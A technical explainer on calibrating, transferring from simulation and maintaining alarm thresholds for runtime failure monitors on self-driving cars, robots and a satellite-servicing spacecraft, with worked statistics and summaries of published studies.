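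After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in steps, testing as it went, and then removed it. The company reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash, so this doesn't show that the delay was unnecessary at the higher speed. Gradual removal is still a good way to check any filter added to reduce a monitor's false alarms.

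### Symptoms, causes and records

| Symptom | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms well above the target on fresh normal runs | Too few calibration runs, calibration runs also used for training, or longer runs in use | Recalibrate on separate runs of realistic length |
| Hardly any false alarms despite a 5% target, and many misses | Threshold fitted to unsmoothed scores, or a curve that fits the tail badly | Process the calibration scores exactly as in use and compare with a percentile |
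| High ROC-AUC but few failures caught | Misplaced threshold, or some safe cases that score higher than most failures | Plot the share of failures caught at tolerable false alarm rates |
| Most failures detected, but late | Long smoothing window, or a score that mainly reflects run length | Compare with a timer and with random alarms |
| Most errors in one condition | Condition missing or rare in the calibration set | Collect fresh runs in that condition |
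| Error rates that jump when the threshold moves slightly | Too few runs with scores near the threshold | Resample the calibration set and collect more runs |
| Good error rates but hardly fewer accidents | Slow, ineffective or harmful fallback | Repeat the same runs with and without the response |
| Operators who dismiss alarms | Failures too rare for the false alarm rate | Calculate false alarms per hour and the share of alarms that are true |
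| Prompt alarms but a late response | Delay or confirmation step after the alarm | Time every step from the score to the brakes |

Someone who has to judge a threshold set by others should ask for these records:

- the definition of failure and the required lead time, with the date on which the engineer fixed them;
- the versions of the machine's software, the monitor and the simulator;
- the source of every run, and the rule for dividing runs between training, calibration and testing;
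- the calculation that produced the threshold, including any smoothing;
- every threshold that anyone tried on the test runs;
- the number of errors and the number of runs behind each error rate, for each condition;
- the lead time in every failing run, and measurements of how long the fallback takes;
- the assumed frequency of failures and the assumed costs of misses and false alarms;
- every delay, filter or override between the alarm and the fallback, with the reason for it;
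- the score at every moment of every test run, so that the assessor can recalculate the error rates at any other threshold.

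## Moving a threshold from simulation to the real machine

A threshold that passes every test in simulation can still be wrong on the real machine, because the threshold is fixed while the scores depend on cameras, motors and lighting that the simulator only imitates.

The more visible problem is that normal scores may be higher on the real machine, which would cause more false alarms. SelfOracle's threshold for a 5% false alarm rate is 0.056. If noise in a real camera raised every score by one standard deviation, or 0.010, about 21% of normal frames would exceed that threshold. Even in simulation, SelfOracle's false alarm rate more than doubled when its developers added bad weather.

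A monitor's scores can rise for reasons unrelated to danger. Ward and colleagues tested their monitor on a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block, and the monitor's scores generally rose when they recoloured the block or reduced its friction. They made these changes to cause failures, so they wanted the scores to rise. But if a simulator has the wrong colours or friction, normal runs on the real machine may also score higher.

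The real machine may instead make more errors while the score stays low, which is harder to notice. Suppose all the networks in an ensemble learned to steer from simulated images in which the road never reflects light. On a wet road, they may all treat the same reflection as a lane marking. Their outputs agree, so the uncertainty score is low, and the car leaves its lane without triggering an alarm. Changing the threshold helps only if failures on the real machine still score higher than normal runs.

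### How far the error rate can move

The total variation distance measures how much two distributions differ. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any one event. For scores grouped into ranges, it is

d = ½ × sum over ranges of |share of simulated runs − share of real runs|

In this invented example, d is half of 6 + 4 + 2 + 3 + 5 percentage points, or 0.10.

| Peak score | Simulated normal runs | Real normal runs |
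|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 40% | 34% |
| 3 to 4 | 30% | 26% |
| 4 to 5 | 15% | 17% |
| 5 to 6 | 10% | 13% |
| Above 6 | 5% | 10% |

A false alarm in a normal run is the event that its peak is above the threshold. The probability of this event can't differ between simulation and reality by more than d, so

real false alarm rate ≤ simulated false alarm rate + d

With the threshold at 6, the simulated rate is 5%, the bound is 15%, and the real rate in the table is 10%. The real rate is below the bound because part of the difference between the distributions lies below the threshold. The bound covers the worst case, in which all of the difference lies above it.

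To certify a target with this bound, the engineer needs a threshold whose simulated rate is at most the target minus the distance d. If d is 0.10, a 15% target requires a simulated rate of 5% or less. A 5% target would require a rate of minus 5% or less, which is impossible. The engineer therefore can't use the bound to certify any threshold for a target smaller than d, even if the threshold's real rate is acceptable.

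The same argument works for misses, but with a separate distance between simulated and real failing runs. Two simulators could match normal driving equally well yet differ greatly in how realistic their crashes are.

The distance is also hard to measure with few runs. Two samples of 50 runs from the same source, with scores sorted into ten equally likely ranges, would appear about 0.24 apart by chance alone. An engineer who has 50 real normal runs would do better to set the threshold from them directly.

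### A small car and its simulated copy

No published study seems to have run one monitor, with one threshold, on both a simulated car and its physical counterpart. In the closest comparison, *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) drove a one-sixteenth-scale radio-controlled car around an 11-metre track and built a copy of the car and track in a simulator. They trained three driving networks separately for each environment, so the scores they compared were of the same kind but did not come from an identical monitor.

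The uncertainty score was the spread of the steering outputs under Monte Carlo dropout. Each network drove 50 laps in its own environment without a failure. The steering angles had similar distributions on the simulated and real cars, but the uncertainty scores were higher on the real one. The difference was negligible for DAVE-2, small for Chauffeur and large for Epoch, so no single correction would suit all three.

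Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise and changing light caused the difference. The monitor's settings may also have contributed. The simulated car ran 64 passes on each image, but the real car ran only 16 because its computer had little memory. A spread calculated from 16 outputs fluctuates more than one calculated from 64. If the outputs follow a normal distribution with a constant true spread, a threshold that gives 5% false alarms with 64 passes gives 15 to 19% with 16, depending on the formula for the variance. An engineer can avoid this by running the monitor in simulation with the same settings the machine will use.

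The team then disturbed the camera images with noise, blur, simulated weather and other effects, and ran 285 tests in each environment. The car left the track in 197 simulated tests and 206 real ones, but the real car failed to get back on the track in 191 tests, compared with 152 in simulation. Deliberate attacks on the network had the opposite pattern, with Chauffeur failing in eight of 12 simulated attacks and in none of the real ones. A threshold tuned on those eight failures would be based on behavior that didn't occur on the real track.

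Simulated scores gave some warning of real failures. The team looked at 86 tests that the simulated car had passed, 25 of which the real car failed. Of those 25 failures, 21 were above the cut-off, which was the median uncertainty in simulation. The team reports missing about 5%, which is 4 of all 86 tests, but those 4 are 16% of the failures (95% interval 5 to 36%). The cut-off also flagged 21 of the 61 tests that the real car completed. It was meant for choosing which tests to repeat on the real track, so these figures don't show how well it would work as an alarm during a drive.

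### A spacecraft study: when the guarantee fails

A spacecraft that approaches a dead satellite to repair or remove it has to estimate the satellite's position and orientation, together called its pose, from camera images. More recently, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, tested whether a conformal guarantee still holds on real images when the threshold comes from computer-generated ones.

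Their network locates 11 known points on the satellite and gives a confidence for each. For each point, they multiply the confidence by the distance in pixels between the estimated and true locations. The image's score is the largest of these values, so it is highest when the network is confidently wrong. As in other conformal methods, the threshold is the score at a given rank among the calibration images.

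This threshold sets the size of an uncertainty region rather than setting off an alarm directly, because the score depends on the true pose, which is unknown in flight. Each estimated point gets a disc whose radius is the threshold divided by the confidence, and the region contains every pose that would put all 11 points inside their discs. At a tolerated error rate of 10%, the region should contain the true pose in at least 90% of images.

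A monitor could raise an alarm when the region is empty, meaning that no pose fits all the discs, or when it is too large for a safe approach. If the threshold is too low, the region is too small and the estimate looks more precise than it is. If the region excludes the true pose but isn't empty, the failure is silent because nothing in the output indicates an error.

Chenni and colleagues trained the network on 47,966 synthetic images and drew the calibration set from another 11,994. The real images showed a physical model of the satellite in a laboratory. Of these, 6,740 were taken in soft light, like that reflected from the Earth, and 2,791 under a strong lamp that imitated direct sunlight.

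They then repeated the calibration after making the synthetic images look real with CycleGAN, a network that learns to change images from one style to another. CycleGAN altered the textures and lighting but kept the satellite's shape and position, so the known poses still applied. The pose network stayed the same. Each cell of the table gives three percentages of the real images: those with the true pose inside the region, those with an empty region, and those with a silent failure.

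| Light and tolerated error rate | Synthetic calibration: inside / empty / silent | Translated calibration: inside / empty / silent |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, 10% | 80.4% / 11.6% / 8.0% | 93.6% / 3.5% / 2.9% |
| Soft, 20% | 31.2% / 27.5% / 41.3% | 92.8% / 5.0% / 2.2% |
| Soft, 30% | 10.4% / 46.1% / 43.5% | 92.1% / 6.5% / 1.3% |
| Direct, 10% | 66.0% / 15.9% / 18.1% | 92.9% / 4.2% / 2.9% |
| Direct, 20% | 10.6% / 48.5% / 40.9% | 91.3% / 6.1% / 2.6% |
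| Direct, 30% | 1.5% / 72.4% / 26.0% | 87.9% / 9.0% / 3.1% |

With synthetic calibration, silent failures reached 43.5% of soft-light images. At the 20% setting in direct light, about four out of five non-empty regions excluded the true pose, so a spacecraft that relied on every non-empty region would usually have been wrong.

Translation reduced silent failures to at most 3.3%. The 3.3% came from a second translation network, DUNIT, whose other results were almost the same as CycleGAN's. Chenni and colleagues use the total variation bound to explain why translation can work. The pose network's errors on translated images need to produce a distribution of scores similar to the one from real images, but the images themselves don't have to look exactly real.

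At the 5% setting, synthetic calibration met its 95% target even though the synthetic and real scores were very different. The true pose was inside the region in 96.6% of soft-light images and 96.8% of direct-light images. Translated calibration fell slightly short, at 94.5% and 93.7%. The difference in scores was clear at the 30% setting, where about 30% of synthetic scores should exceed the threshold but 98.5% of direct-light scores did, so the distance between the two distributions was probably close to 0.7 or more. A test at the 5% setting alone would have missed this difference, so an engineer should test a transferred threshold at every setting the operator might use.

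Calibrating on CycleGAN-translated images also made the regions much larger. In the two example images that Chenni and colleagues examined at the 10% setting, the median disc radius was about 11 pixels with synthetic calibration and 86 to 111 pixels with CycleGAN. The larger regions made the average pose within them less accurate. A monitor that raised an alarm for large regions would probably interrupt more approaches.

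The test also favoured translation because the translation networks learned what real images look like from the test images themselves, although without their poses. Before a mission, engineers may have only laboratory images, and a kind of glare missing from those could bring back the silent failures. Chenni and colleagues claim no formal guarantee, because measuring the remaining distance would require real images with known poses.

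### Calibrating on perturbed runs

If no real images are available to imitate, an engineer can vary the runs deliberately. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash and colleagues tested a *SAFE*-type detector whose threshold changes during the run. To get more calibration runs, they added irrelevant objects to the scene or reworded the instruction, and had the robot repeat the task. In simulation, for example, this added 53 successful runs to the 45 ordinary ones available to calibrate the detector for one robot model, π0.

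Using perturbed runs for training can improve the score, and using them for calibration can improve the threshold. The table gives F1 averaged over nine settings from 10 to 90%. The test runs included new kinds of scene and instruction. OpenVLA and π0-FAST are other robot models.

| Method | Simulated, π0 | Simulated, OpenVLA | Real, π0 | Real, π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs only | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
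| Perturbed runs added to calibration | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Perturbed runs added to training and calibration | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Always predicting failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Changing only the calibration runs made little difference to F1, and most of the improvement came from training. With π0 on the real robot, every version scored below 0.73, the F1 from always predicting failure. That rule catches every failure, and its precision equals the share of runs that fail, p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). A value of 0.73 means that about 58% of the test runs failed. The detector's F1 never exceeded 0.67 at any individual setting from 2 to 90%. An F1 of 0.54 is no evidence of a good monitor, because always predicting failure scores higher and would be useless as a monitor.

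Rajaprakash and colleagues also report improvements in ROC-AUC, but they add up the area only over the false alarm rates that their chosen settings produce. A monitor that always predicts failure therefore gets zero, although uninformative scores normally get 0.5. Their values, such as 0.38 for *SAFECAST* with π0 on the real robot, aren't comparable with the ROC-AUC of other monitors.

The most useful result for moving a threshold comes from a detector trained entirely in simulation, with its threshold set using perturbed runs on the real robot. Its average F1 was 0.523, compared with 0.478 when both training and calibration used real runs. (The 0.478 matches an average over 15 settings, which explains why the table gives 0.54 for the same method.) Simulation supplied far more training runs, which may explain the advantage. But both values are well below 0.73, and the real perturbed calibration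 runs included only nine successes. Because the threshold depends only on successful runs, nine are too few to guarantee a false alarm rate below 10%.

Adding more kinds of perturbation didn't reliably help. When Rajaprakash and colleagues pooled all their perturbations, including new lighting and table textures, the detector generally did worse than with only irrelevant objects and reworded instructions. Dang and colleagues found similar results for image classifiers. The perturbations should therefore match changes the engineer expects on the real machine.

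### Recalibrating on real runs

If the engineer can collect normal runs on the real machine, the simplest remedy is to keep the monitor trained in simulation and reset its threshold using scores from those runs. While a person supervises the machine, the monitor can record scores with its alarm disconnected from the fallback, so false alarms do no harm. As in simulation, 19 runs are enough to keep the false alarm rate at or below 5% on average.

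The ranking should use only the real runs, not a mix of real and simulated ones. Suppose an engineer pools 1,000 simulated runs with 20 real ones and sets the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate. Fifty runs will have peaks above the threshold, and all 20 real runs could be among them. In that case, the monitor would raise a false alarm in every real run, even though the rate across the pool would be about 5%.

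Even a few real runs can show whether the simulated threshold is suspect. If the simulator is accurate, about half of 20 real peaks should be above the median simulated peak, and there is only about a 1% chance that 16 or more would be on the same side of it. This test also detects real scores that are lower than the simulated ones, which a count of false alarms would miss. It can't detect a difference confined to the highest scores, so the engineer should also count false alarms.

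Recalibrating on normal runs still leaves the miss rate unknown. In the SelfOracle example, where every normal score rises by 0.010, the threshold has to move from 0.056 to about 0.066. If the scores before a failure also rise by 0.010, the monitor catches as many failures as before. If they don't rise, it misses about as many additional failures as it would after a change from the 5% setting to the 1% setting. Simulated failing runs can't show whether the scores before a failure will rise on the real machine.

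Only real failures can establish the miss rate, and some machines can fail safely. A small car can leave a track without hurting anyone, and Kim and colleagues let their robot spill rice 50 times. Such tests need labels, which are harder to get outside a simulator. The small car in *Mind the Gap!*, for example, couldn't measure its position on the track. Stocco and colleagues made simulated images with known positions look real, then used them to train a network that estimates the car's position from its real camera. The network's average error was 2.3 centimetres, or about 4% of the track's width, which is small enough to label all but the closest cases.

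### Reweighting the simulated runs

Sometimes the simulator is accurate in each condition but has the wrong mix of conditions. The engineer can then give every simulated run a weight, called a likelihood ratio:

weight = how often the condition occurs in use / how often it occurs in simulation

Suppose 160 of 200 simulated normal runs are dry and 40 are rainy, but half of all real runs will be in rain. Each dry run gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each rainy run gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The engineer then estimates the false alarm rate on the real machine by adding up the weights of the runs above the threshold and dividing by the total weight.

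Weighting makes the sample less informative, because a few runs now count for a lot. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted runs would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 200²/312.5, or 128. If the simulator had produced only four rainy runs, each would have a weight of 25, and the effective sample size would fall to about 16. The estimated false alarm rate in rain would depend only on those four runs, no matter how many dry runs there were.

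A conformal guarantee also has to allow for the weight of the run in progress, as if its peak were above the threshold:

(weights of runs above the threshold + weight of the new run) / (sum of all weights + weight of the new run) ≤ α

When all weights equal 1, this is the ordinary ranking rule. With four rainy runs, the new run's weight alone makes the left side 25/225, or 11%, so no finite threshold can guarantee 5% in that run. The engineer has to simulate more rainy runs.

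When many conditions vary at once, a classifier can estimate the weights by learning to tell simulated runs from real ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of both, a run's estimated weight is the classifier's probability that the run is real divided by its probability that the run is simulated. A short list of relevant conditions, such as speed, rainfall and traffic, is a more useful input than raw images, because a classifier can usually recognise a simulator's graphics and would then give nearly all simulated runs weights close to zero.

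Reweighting can't add anything that the simulator lacks. If no simulated image contains lens flare, reweighting can't reveal how lens flare affects the score. Reweighting also assumes that rainy runs have the same distribution of scores in simulation as on the road. A few real runs in each important condition can test this assumption.

### Allowing for a bounded shift

Without real runs or known frequencies, an engineer can assume a maximum distance between the simulated and real distributions and set a more cautious threshold. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, show how to do this with several measures of distance. For total variation, the calculation reduces to the ordinary ranking formula with a smaller tolerated rate:

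k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α + ε)⌉

where ε is the assumed maximum distance. For a 5% target on the real machine, this gives the following requirements.

| Assumed distance | Rate allowed in simulation | Fewest simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 19 |
| 0.02 | 3% | 33 |
| 0.04 | 1% | 99 |
| 0.05 or more | None | No number is enough |

This correction raises the threshold for limiting false alarms. To limit misses, the engineer makes the same correction to the ranking of failing runs, which lowers the threshold. The corrections therefore make it harder to meet both targets.

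Zhao and colleagues use the method with a forecast instead of a fixed alarm score. Their monitor predicts the margin by which the system will meet its safety requirement, then subtracts an allowance for prediction error. It would raise an alarm if the result were zero or less. The allowance is calculated from the calibration runs and increases with the assumed shift, so assuming a larger shift leads to more alarms.

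The first test used a simulated F-16 fighter aircraft that had to stay above 60 feet. The standard deviation of the random variation in its height was increased from 3 feet to 3.5, and the target was an allowance large enough in 80% of runs. With an assumed distance of 0.142, the corrected version met this target, but the ordinary one didn't.

This guarantee limits silent failures to 20% of all runs, not 20% of failing runs. If 10% of runs fail, a monitor could miss every failure and still satisfy the guarantee.

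The second test used a simulated robot arm that carries a box past a person. Both the calibration and test runs came from the simulator, so the results don't show how well the method works on a real machine. The test runs differed from the calibration runs only in the box's starting position, which came from a 20-centimetre square shifted by one centimetre in each direction. The total variation distance between the two distributions of starting positions is about 0.10. Zhao and colleagues estimated distances of 0.051 and 0.076 between the resulting scores, depending on the version of the monitor.

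The distances between scores are smaller because applying the same processing to two distributions can't increase the total variation distance between them. If the only difference is a known change in starting positions, the distance between the two distributions of starting positions is an upper limit on the distance between the scores, and an engineer can use it to choose ε without real runs. This method doesn't help with unknown differences, such as how a worn gripper behaves. Zhao and colleagues needed 800 runs from each distribution for their estimates, and an engineer with 800 real runs could recalibrate the threshold instead. In practice, Zhao and colleagues suggest treating ε as a tuning parameter.

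An engineer can also use the calculation to find how much shift a threshold tolerates. With 999 simulated normal runs and the threshold at the tenth-highest peak, the guaranteed false-alarm rate in simulation is 1%. A 5% limit then holds on the real machine if the distance is at most 0.04. Within that limit, twenty real normal runs should produce at most one false alarm on average. Four or more would have less than a 2% chance of occurring at a true rate of 5%, so the engineer would then have good reason to think that the real distance was larger than 0.04.

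## Keeping a threshold valid in operation

A threshold that suits the real machine when it enters service can go stale as the machine's surroundings, sensors and software change.

A change of terrain alone can push a monitor's false alarm rate above the level its threshold was set for. Yu and Liu (2026), in *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation*, trained a detector that compares a robot's last two seconds of movement with a reference recording of normal movement. They set its threshold in one simulator so that 1% of normal windows would raise an alarm, then tested it on five kinds of robot in another simulator with different physics. On flat ground, the false alarm rate stayed at 1%, and the detector flagged 97% of windows in which they had altered properties such as mass and friction. On rough ground, the false alarm rate rose to as much as 7% and detection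 fell to 80%.

Sensor wear can raise or lower the score. Scratches on a lens add detail that an autoencoder can't rebuild, so they raise SelfOracle's score and cause false alarms. A camera that slowly goes out of focus could lower the score, because autoencoders produce blurry copies and a blurry image is easier to match. The monitor would then raise fewer alarms as the camera's images got worse.

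### When a better controller makes the car less safe

A new version of the driving software can make a threshold out of date, even if the software has improved. Engineers would like to test the controller (the part that drives) and the monitor separately. They could then multiply the controller's crash rate by the share of crashes the monitor fails to prevent to estimate the whole system's crash rate, and repeat only the controller's tests after each update. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested whether that share stays the same as the controller learns.

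Their simulated car learned to drive by trial and error in CARLA, and they saved five successive versions of its controller, C1 to C5. They used the same monitor throughout, which tracked objects with a laser scanner, estimated their relative speed and braked when an object came within braking distance. This monitor used a fixed rule, but a learned threshold can have the same problem.

Each controller drove 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. The team first ran each scenario without the monitor. If the car crashed, they repeated the recorded actions and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. This showed whether the monitor would have prevented that crash. In this setup, the monitor could never cause a crash, for example by braking in front of another car.

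The table gives the results in the lightest traffic.

| Controller | Crashes per km, no monitor | Crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| C2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| C3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 |
| C4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 |
| C5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

C5 crashed 42% less often than C2 without the monitor, but slightly more often with it. The reversal was clearest with twice as many vehicles on the road, where C5 crashed 26% less often without the monitor and 18% more often with it. Averaged over all four traffic levels, the crash rate with the monitor was 0.154 per km for C2 and 0.174 for C5. An engineer who assumed the monitor would work as well with C5 as with C2 would have predicted 0.107 for C5, which is 39% too low.

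A single step of training could also have this effect. With twice as many pedestrians, C4 crashed 6% less often than C3 when neither had the monitor, but 7% more often when both did. Each rate comes from at most 600 crashes, so a change this small could be due to chance. The rise between C2 and C5 could also be due to chance at any one traffic level, although the rate rose at all four. The fall in the share of crashes prevented is far too large to be due to chance.

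Terrosi and colleagues attribute this fall to a change in the mix of dangers. In the invented example below, the monitor prevents 90% of crashes with objects straight ahead but only 20% of those with objects that cut in from the side.

| Controller | Dangers ahead | Dangers from the side | Crashes prevented | Crashes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 76 of 100 (76%) | 24 |
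| After training, fewer dangers ahead | 30 | 20 | 31 of 50 (62%) | 19 |
| After training, also more from the side | 30 | 30 | 33 of 60 (55%) | 27 |

If training only removes dangers that the monitor handles well, the monitor prevents a smaller share of crashes but the car still becomes safer. The car becomes less safe when the controller also gets into more dangers that the monitor handles badly. That must have happened between C2 and C5 if the rise in crashes was real, but the study doesn't report which kinds of crash remained.

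A threshold learned from failing runs has the same weakness, because a new controller may fail in other ways. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to test the controller and monitor together whenever the controller changes, which is much more work than testing them separately. Their car was unrealistically unsafe, so they present the results as proof that the problem can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is.

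### Noticing a stale threshold before an accident

The simplest check compares the number of alarms with the number expected at the specified rate. If the threshold should give false alarms in 5% of normal runs, the expected number in 200 independent normal runs is 10.

| False alarms in 200 normal runs | Chance if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 0.9% |
| 16 or more | 4.4% |
| 18 or more | 1.2% |
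| 20 or more | 0.3% |

Eighteen or more alarms would be good evidence that the rate is now above 5%. If the true rate had doubled to 10%, this check would detect the increase about 70% of the time. Three or fewer alarms would suggest that the scores have fallen, which also needs investigating because the scores before a failure may have fallen too.

The limit of 18 is based on an initial false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, but a threshold set from 199 calibration runs may have given a rate somewhat above or below that. When this uncertainty is included, the chance of 18 or more false alarms under unchanged conditions is about 6%, so the engineer should raise the limit to about 22.

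When failures are rare, operators can estimate the share of in-service runs with a false alarm by counting all runs with an alarm, even if nobody knows which alarms were false. If one run in 1,000 would fail, true alarms add at most 0.1 percentage points to the share of runs with an alarm.

An alarm count can't show whether misses have increased. In the City study, the false alarm rate was slightly lower with C5 than with C2 at every traffic level, so counting alarms would not have revealed a problem. Near misses give some warning. If the machine often comes close to a safety limit without an alarm, the threshold is suspect even though nothing has crashed.

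Scores can also drift without crossing the threshold, so the engineer should compare the whole distribution of peak scores with the original one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this by finding the largest gap between the shares of old and new peaks below any given score. If 50% of the original peaks were below 4 but only 30% of the recent ones are, the gap at that score is 20 percentage points. With 200 runs in each group, the largest gap has only a 1% chance of exceeding about 16 points if nothing has changed.

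The comparison should always use the original calibration runs, not last month's, because a slow change may be too small to notice from one month to the next. Yu and Liu report a similar limit for their detector, which responds weakly to changes that are slow relative to its two-second window.

After a change to the monitor or the image processing, the engineer can replay logged runs through the new software and check whether the scores have changed. Old recordings are much less useful for testing a new controller, which would have steered differently and met different dangers. The engineer needs new simulated runs of that controller, including failures, and should repeat the failures with the fallback active, as Terrosi and colleagues did.

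### Outcomes that the fallback hides

When an alarm makes a car brake and no crash follows, either the braking prevented a crash or the alarm was false. Operators can't tell which, so they don't know the miss rate. Suppose a fleet has 300 such alarms in a year, and two crashes without an alarm. The monitor missed two failures out of five if three of the alarms prevented a crash, but two out of 20 if 18 did.

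The missing outcomes also distort any threshold that an engineer recalculates from field data. If the engineer leaves out the interrupted runs, all the remaining peaks are below the current threshold, so a new threshold that 5% of them exceed has to be lower. Repeating this every month raises the share of runs with an alarm from 5% to 43% after ten updates, even if conditions never change.

Counting every interrupted run as normal can instead set the threshold too high. If failures become more common, their high scores enter the calibration set as normal ones and raise the threshold. The fallback may also stop the score from rising further, so the recording of an interrupted run shows that its peak would have exceeded the threshold, but not by how much.

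When a machine's failures do little harm, as with a parcel-sorting robot, the engineer can ignore a random one in ten alarms and record what happens. Each failure that follows an ignored alarm then represents about ten that would have happened if the engineer had ignored every alarm. For a car, it is safer to recreate the situation in the simulator and continue from there without the fallback, although the accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the simulator.

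### Relearning from field data

*Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Tonella, 2021) describes a way to reduce SelfOracle's false alarms by retraining its autoencoder on images from operation. The images need no labels, because the autoencoder only has to copy them, but the method must decide which images are normal. It does this with a separate measure of how well the car is driving. If SelfOracle raises an alarm while the car is near the centre of the road, or while the steering network's uncertainty is low, the method treats the alarm as false and uses the image for retraining. Images that the autoencoder copies badly get more weight. After retraining, the method sets a new threshold for the same false alarm rate.

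In one of the best versions, false alarms in sunny conditions fell from an average of 149 frames per track to 11 when the program used uncertainty, and to 3 when it used the car's position. In rain, the monitor caught 91% of failures three seconds ahead, up from 73% before retraining.

These results use the old threshold, not the relearned one. Retraining lowers the scores of normal images, so a new threshold set for 5% false alarms would be lower, which should bring false alarms back to about 5% and catch more failures. The normal images also came from the same sunny tracks as the original training images. The tests therefore show that retraining can fill gaps in the original data, but not that it can adapt a monitor to a new season.

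The main danger of retraining the monitor is that it will stop flagging conditions that are becoming unsafe. Stocco and Tonella warn that if the car happens to drive well in conditions that should count as abnormal, retraining on them may make the monitor less sensitive to similar conditions. They didn't observe this in their experiments.

Regularly resetting the threshold from recent scores causes the same problem, even without retraining. Suppose scores on normal frames rise by 2% a month because a part is wearing out, and each month the engineer resets SelfOracle's threshold to the score that 5% of the previous month's frames exceeded. The false alarm rate stays just under 6%, so nothing looks wrong. After two years, the threshold has risen from 0.056 to 0.090, and about 60% of normal frames score above the original threshold.

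### Adjusting the threshold after every run

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the tolerated rate after each result instead of waiting for a new calibration set. They designed it for prediction ranges, but it also works for an alarm threshold. The update rule is

new α = old α + γ × (target − error)

where the error is 1 if the last normal run had a false alarm and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the size of the steps. The engineer puts the new α into the usual ranking formula to get the next threshold.

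With a target of 5% and γ = 0.01, a false alarm lowers α by 0.95 percentage points and a run without one raises it by 0.05 points. One false alarm therefore cancels out 19 runs without one, as a 5% rate requires. The table uses the peaks of 200 calibration runs to show what happens after several false alarms in a row.

| False alarms in a row | α | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | Tenth-highest peak |
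| 1 | 4.05% | Eighth-highest |
| 2 | 3.1% | Sixth-highest |
| 3 | 2.15% | Fourth-highest |
| 4 | 1.2% | Second-highest |
| 5 | 0.25% | None, so the monitor raises no alarms |

The rule guarantees that the false alarm rate will approach the target over time, however the scores change. With these settings, the measured rate after T normal runs is within 96/T of the target. This bound is about one percentage point after 10,000 runs, but 96 percentage points after 100, which guarantees almost nothing.

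The guarantee covers only false alarms, and the update works only if false alarms are identified correctly. Suppose a brake fault causes five true alarms in a row, and the program counts them all as false because the fallback prevented every failure. The monitor then switches off for the next five runs, while the fault is still there. A fixed upper limit on the threshold prevents this, but the false alarm rate may then stay above the target. That is the better outcome, because someone will notice the alarms and look for the cause.

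### Correcting the simulator before relearning

If operation differs from simulation, the engineer can correct the simulator and then generate new calibration runs. Neural Fidelity Calibration, which Yu and Liu first described in 2025, corrects the simulator while the robot is working. When their detector raises an alarm, a neural network uses the last two seconds of movement to estimate the robot's physical properties, such as the friction of each wheel. It also estimates the remaining differences between simulation and operation, including errors in the robot's map of the ground. The program applies many plausible combinations of these estimates to simulated copies of the robot and retrains the driving policy on those copies. One round of retraining takes 0.2 seconds.

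In the real-world test, a four-wheeled robot with a broken front axle drove through snow, mud and wet grass. It completed 70% of its 27 runs on rough ground when its policy was trained with the corrected simulator, compared with 26% when the policy learned directly from the real runs. Correcting only the physical properties gave 52%. The method also identified the broken wheel, whose estimated resistance to turning was close to zero.

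The detector flagged all 2,160 recordings from the real robot, but the axle was broken in every one, so the detector's false alarm rate on a healthy robot is unknown. A detector that always raised an alarm would have done equally well. Yu and Liu update the detector only after the mission and report no results for a relearned threshold.

The method may produce a simulator that matches recent operation but has the wrong properties. Yu and Liu note that different combinations of properties can explain the same short movement. For example, a heavy load and a weak motor can both make a robot accelerate slowly, but they may lead to different failures. An engineer who relearns a threshold from the wrong combination would tune it to failures that the real robot doesn't have.

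Retraining the policy also creates a new controller, possibly several times a minute, while the detector's threshold stays the same. The City study gives good reason to worry about this. It would be safer to retrain offline in the corrected simulator, then test the new policy and the threshold together before deploying them.

### When to recalibrate, restrict or withdraw

The engineer should recalibrate before any expected change that can affect the score, such as a new camera, a new route or the first winter. Recalibrating requires fresh normal runs in the new conditions. A new controller also requires fresh failing runs, and the old controller should stay in service until the new one has passed its tests with the monitor attached. A program may lower the threshold automatically, but a person should check whether the machine has become less safe before approving any increase.

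The operator should restrict the system as soon as a check fails and keep the restrictions until someone has found the cause. That may mean returning to the previous software, keeping to places and weather that the calibration runs covered, or putting a person in charge. Driving more slowly can also help, because it gives the fallback more time. The same restrictions suit a new season until there are enough runs from it.

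A fall in the share of failures caught isn't enough reason to withdraw a monitor. Even with C5, the City monitor prevented more than half the crashes, although the experiment ignored any crashes that its braking might have caused. Withdrawal makes sense when no threshold keeps both error rates acceptable on fresh runs, or when the monitor's stops do more harm than they prevent. After withdrawal, the machine can continue only where it is safe enough without the monitor. If the machine repeatedly breaks its safety requirements in the new conditions, Stocco and Tonella advise shutting it down for retraining and testing, because monitoring is no longer an option.
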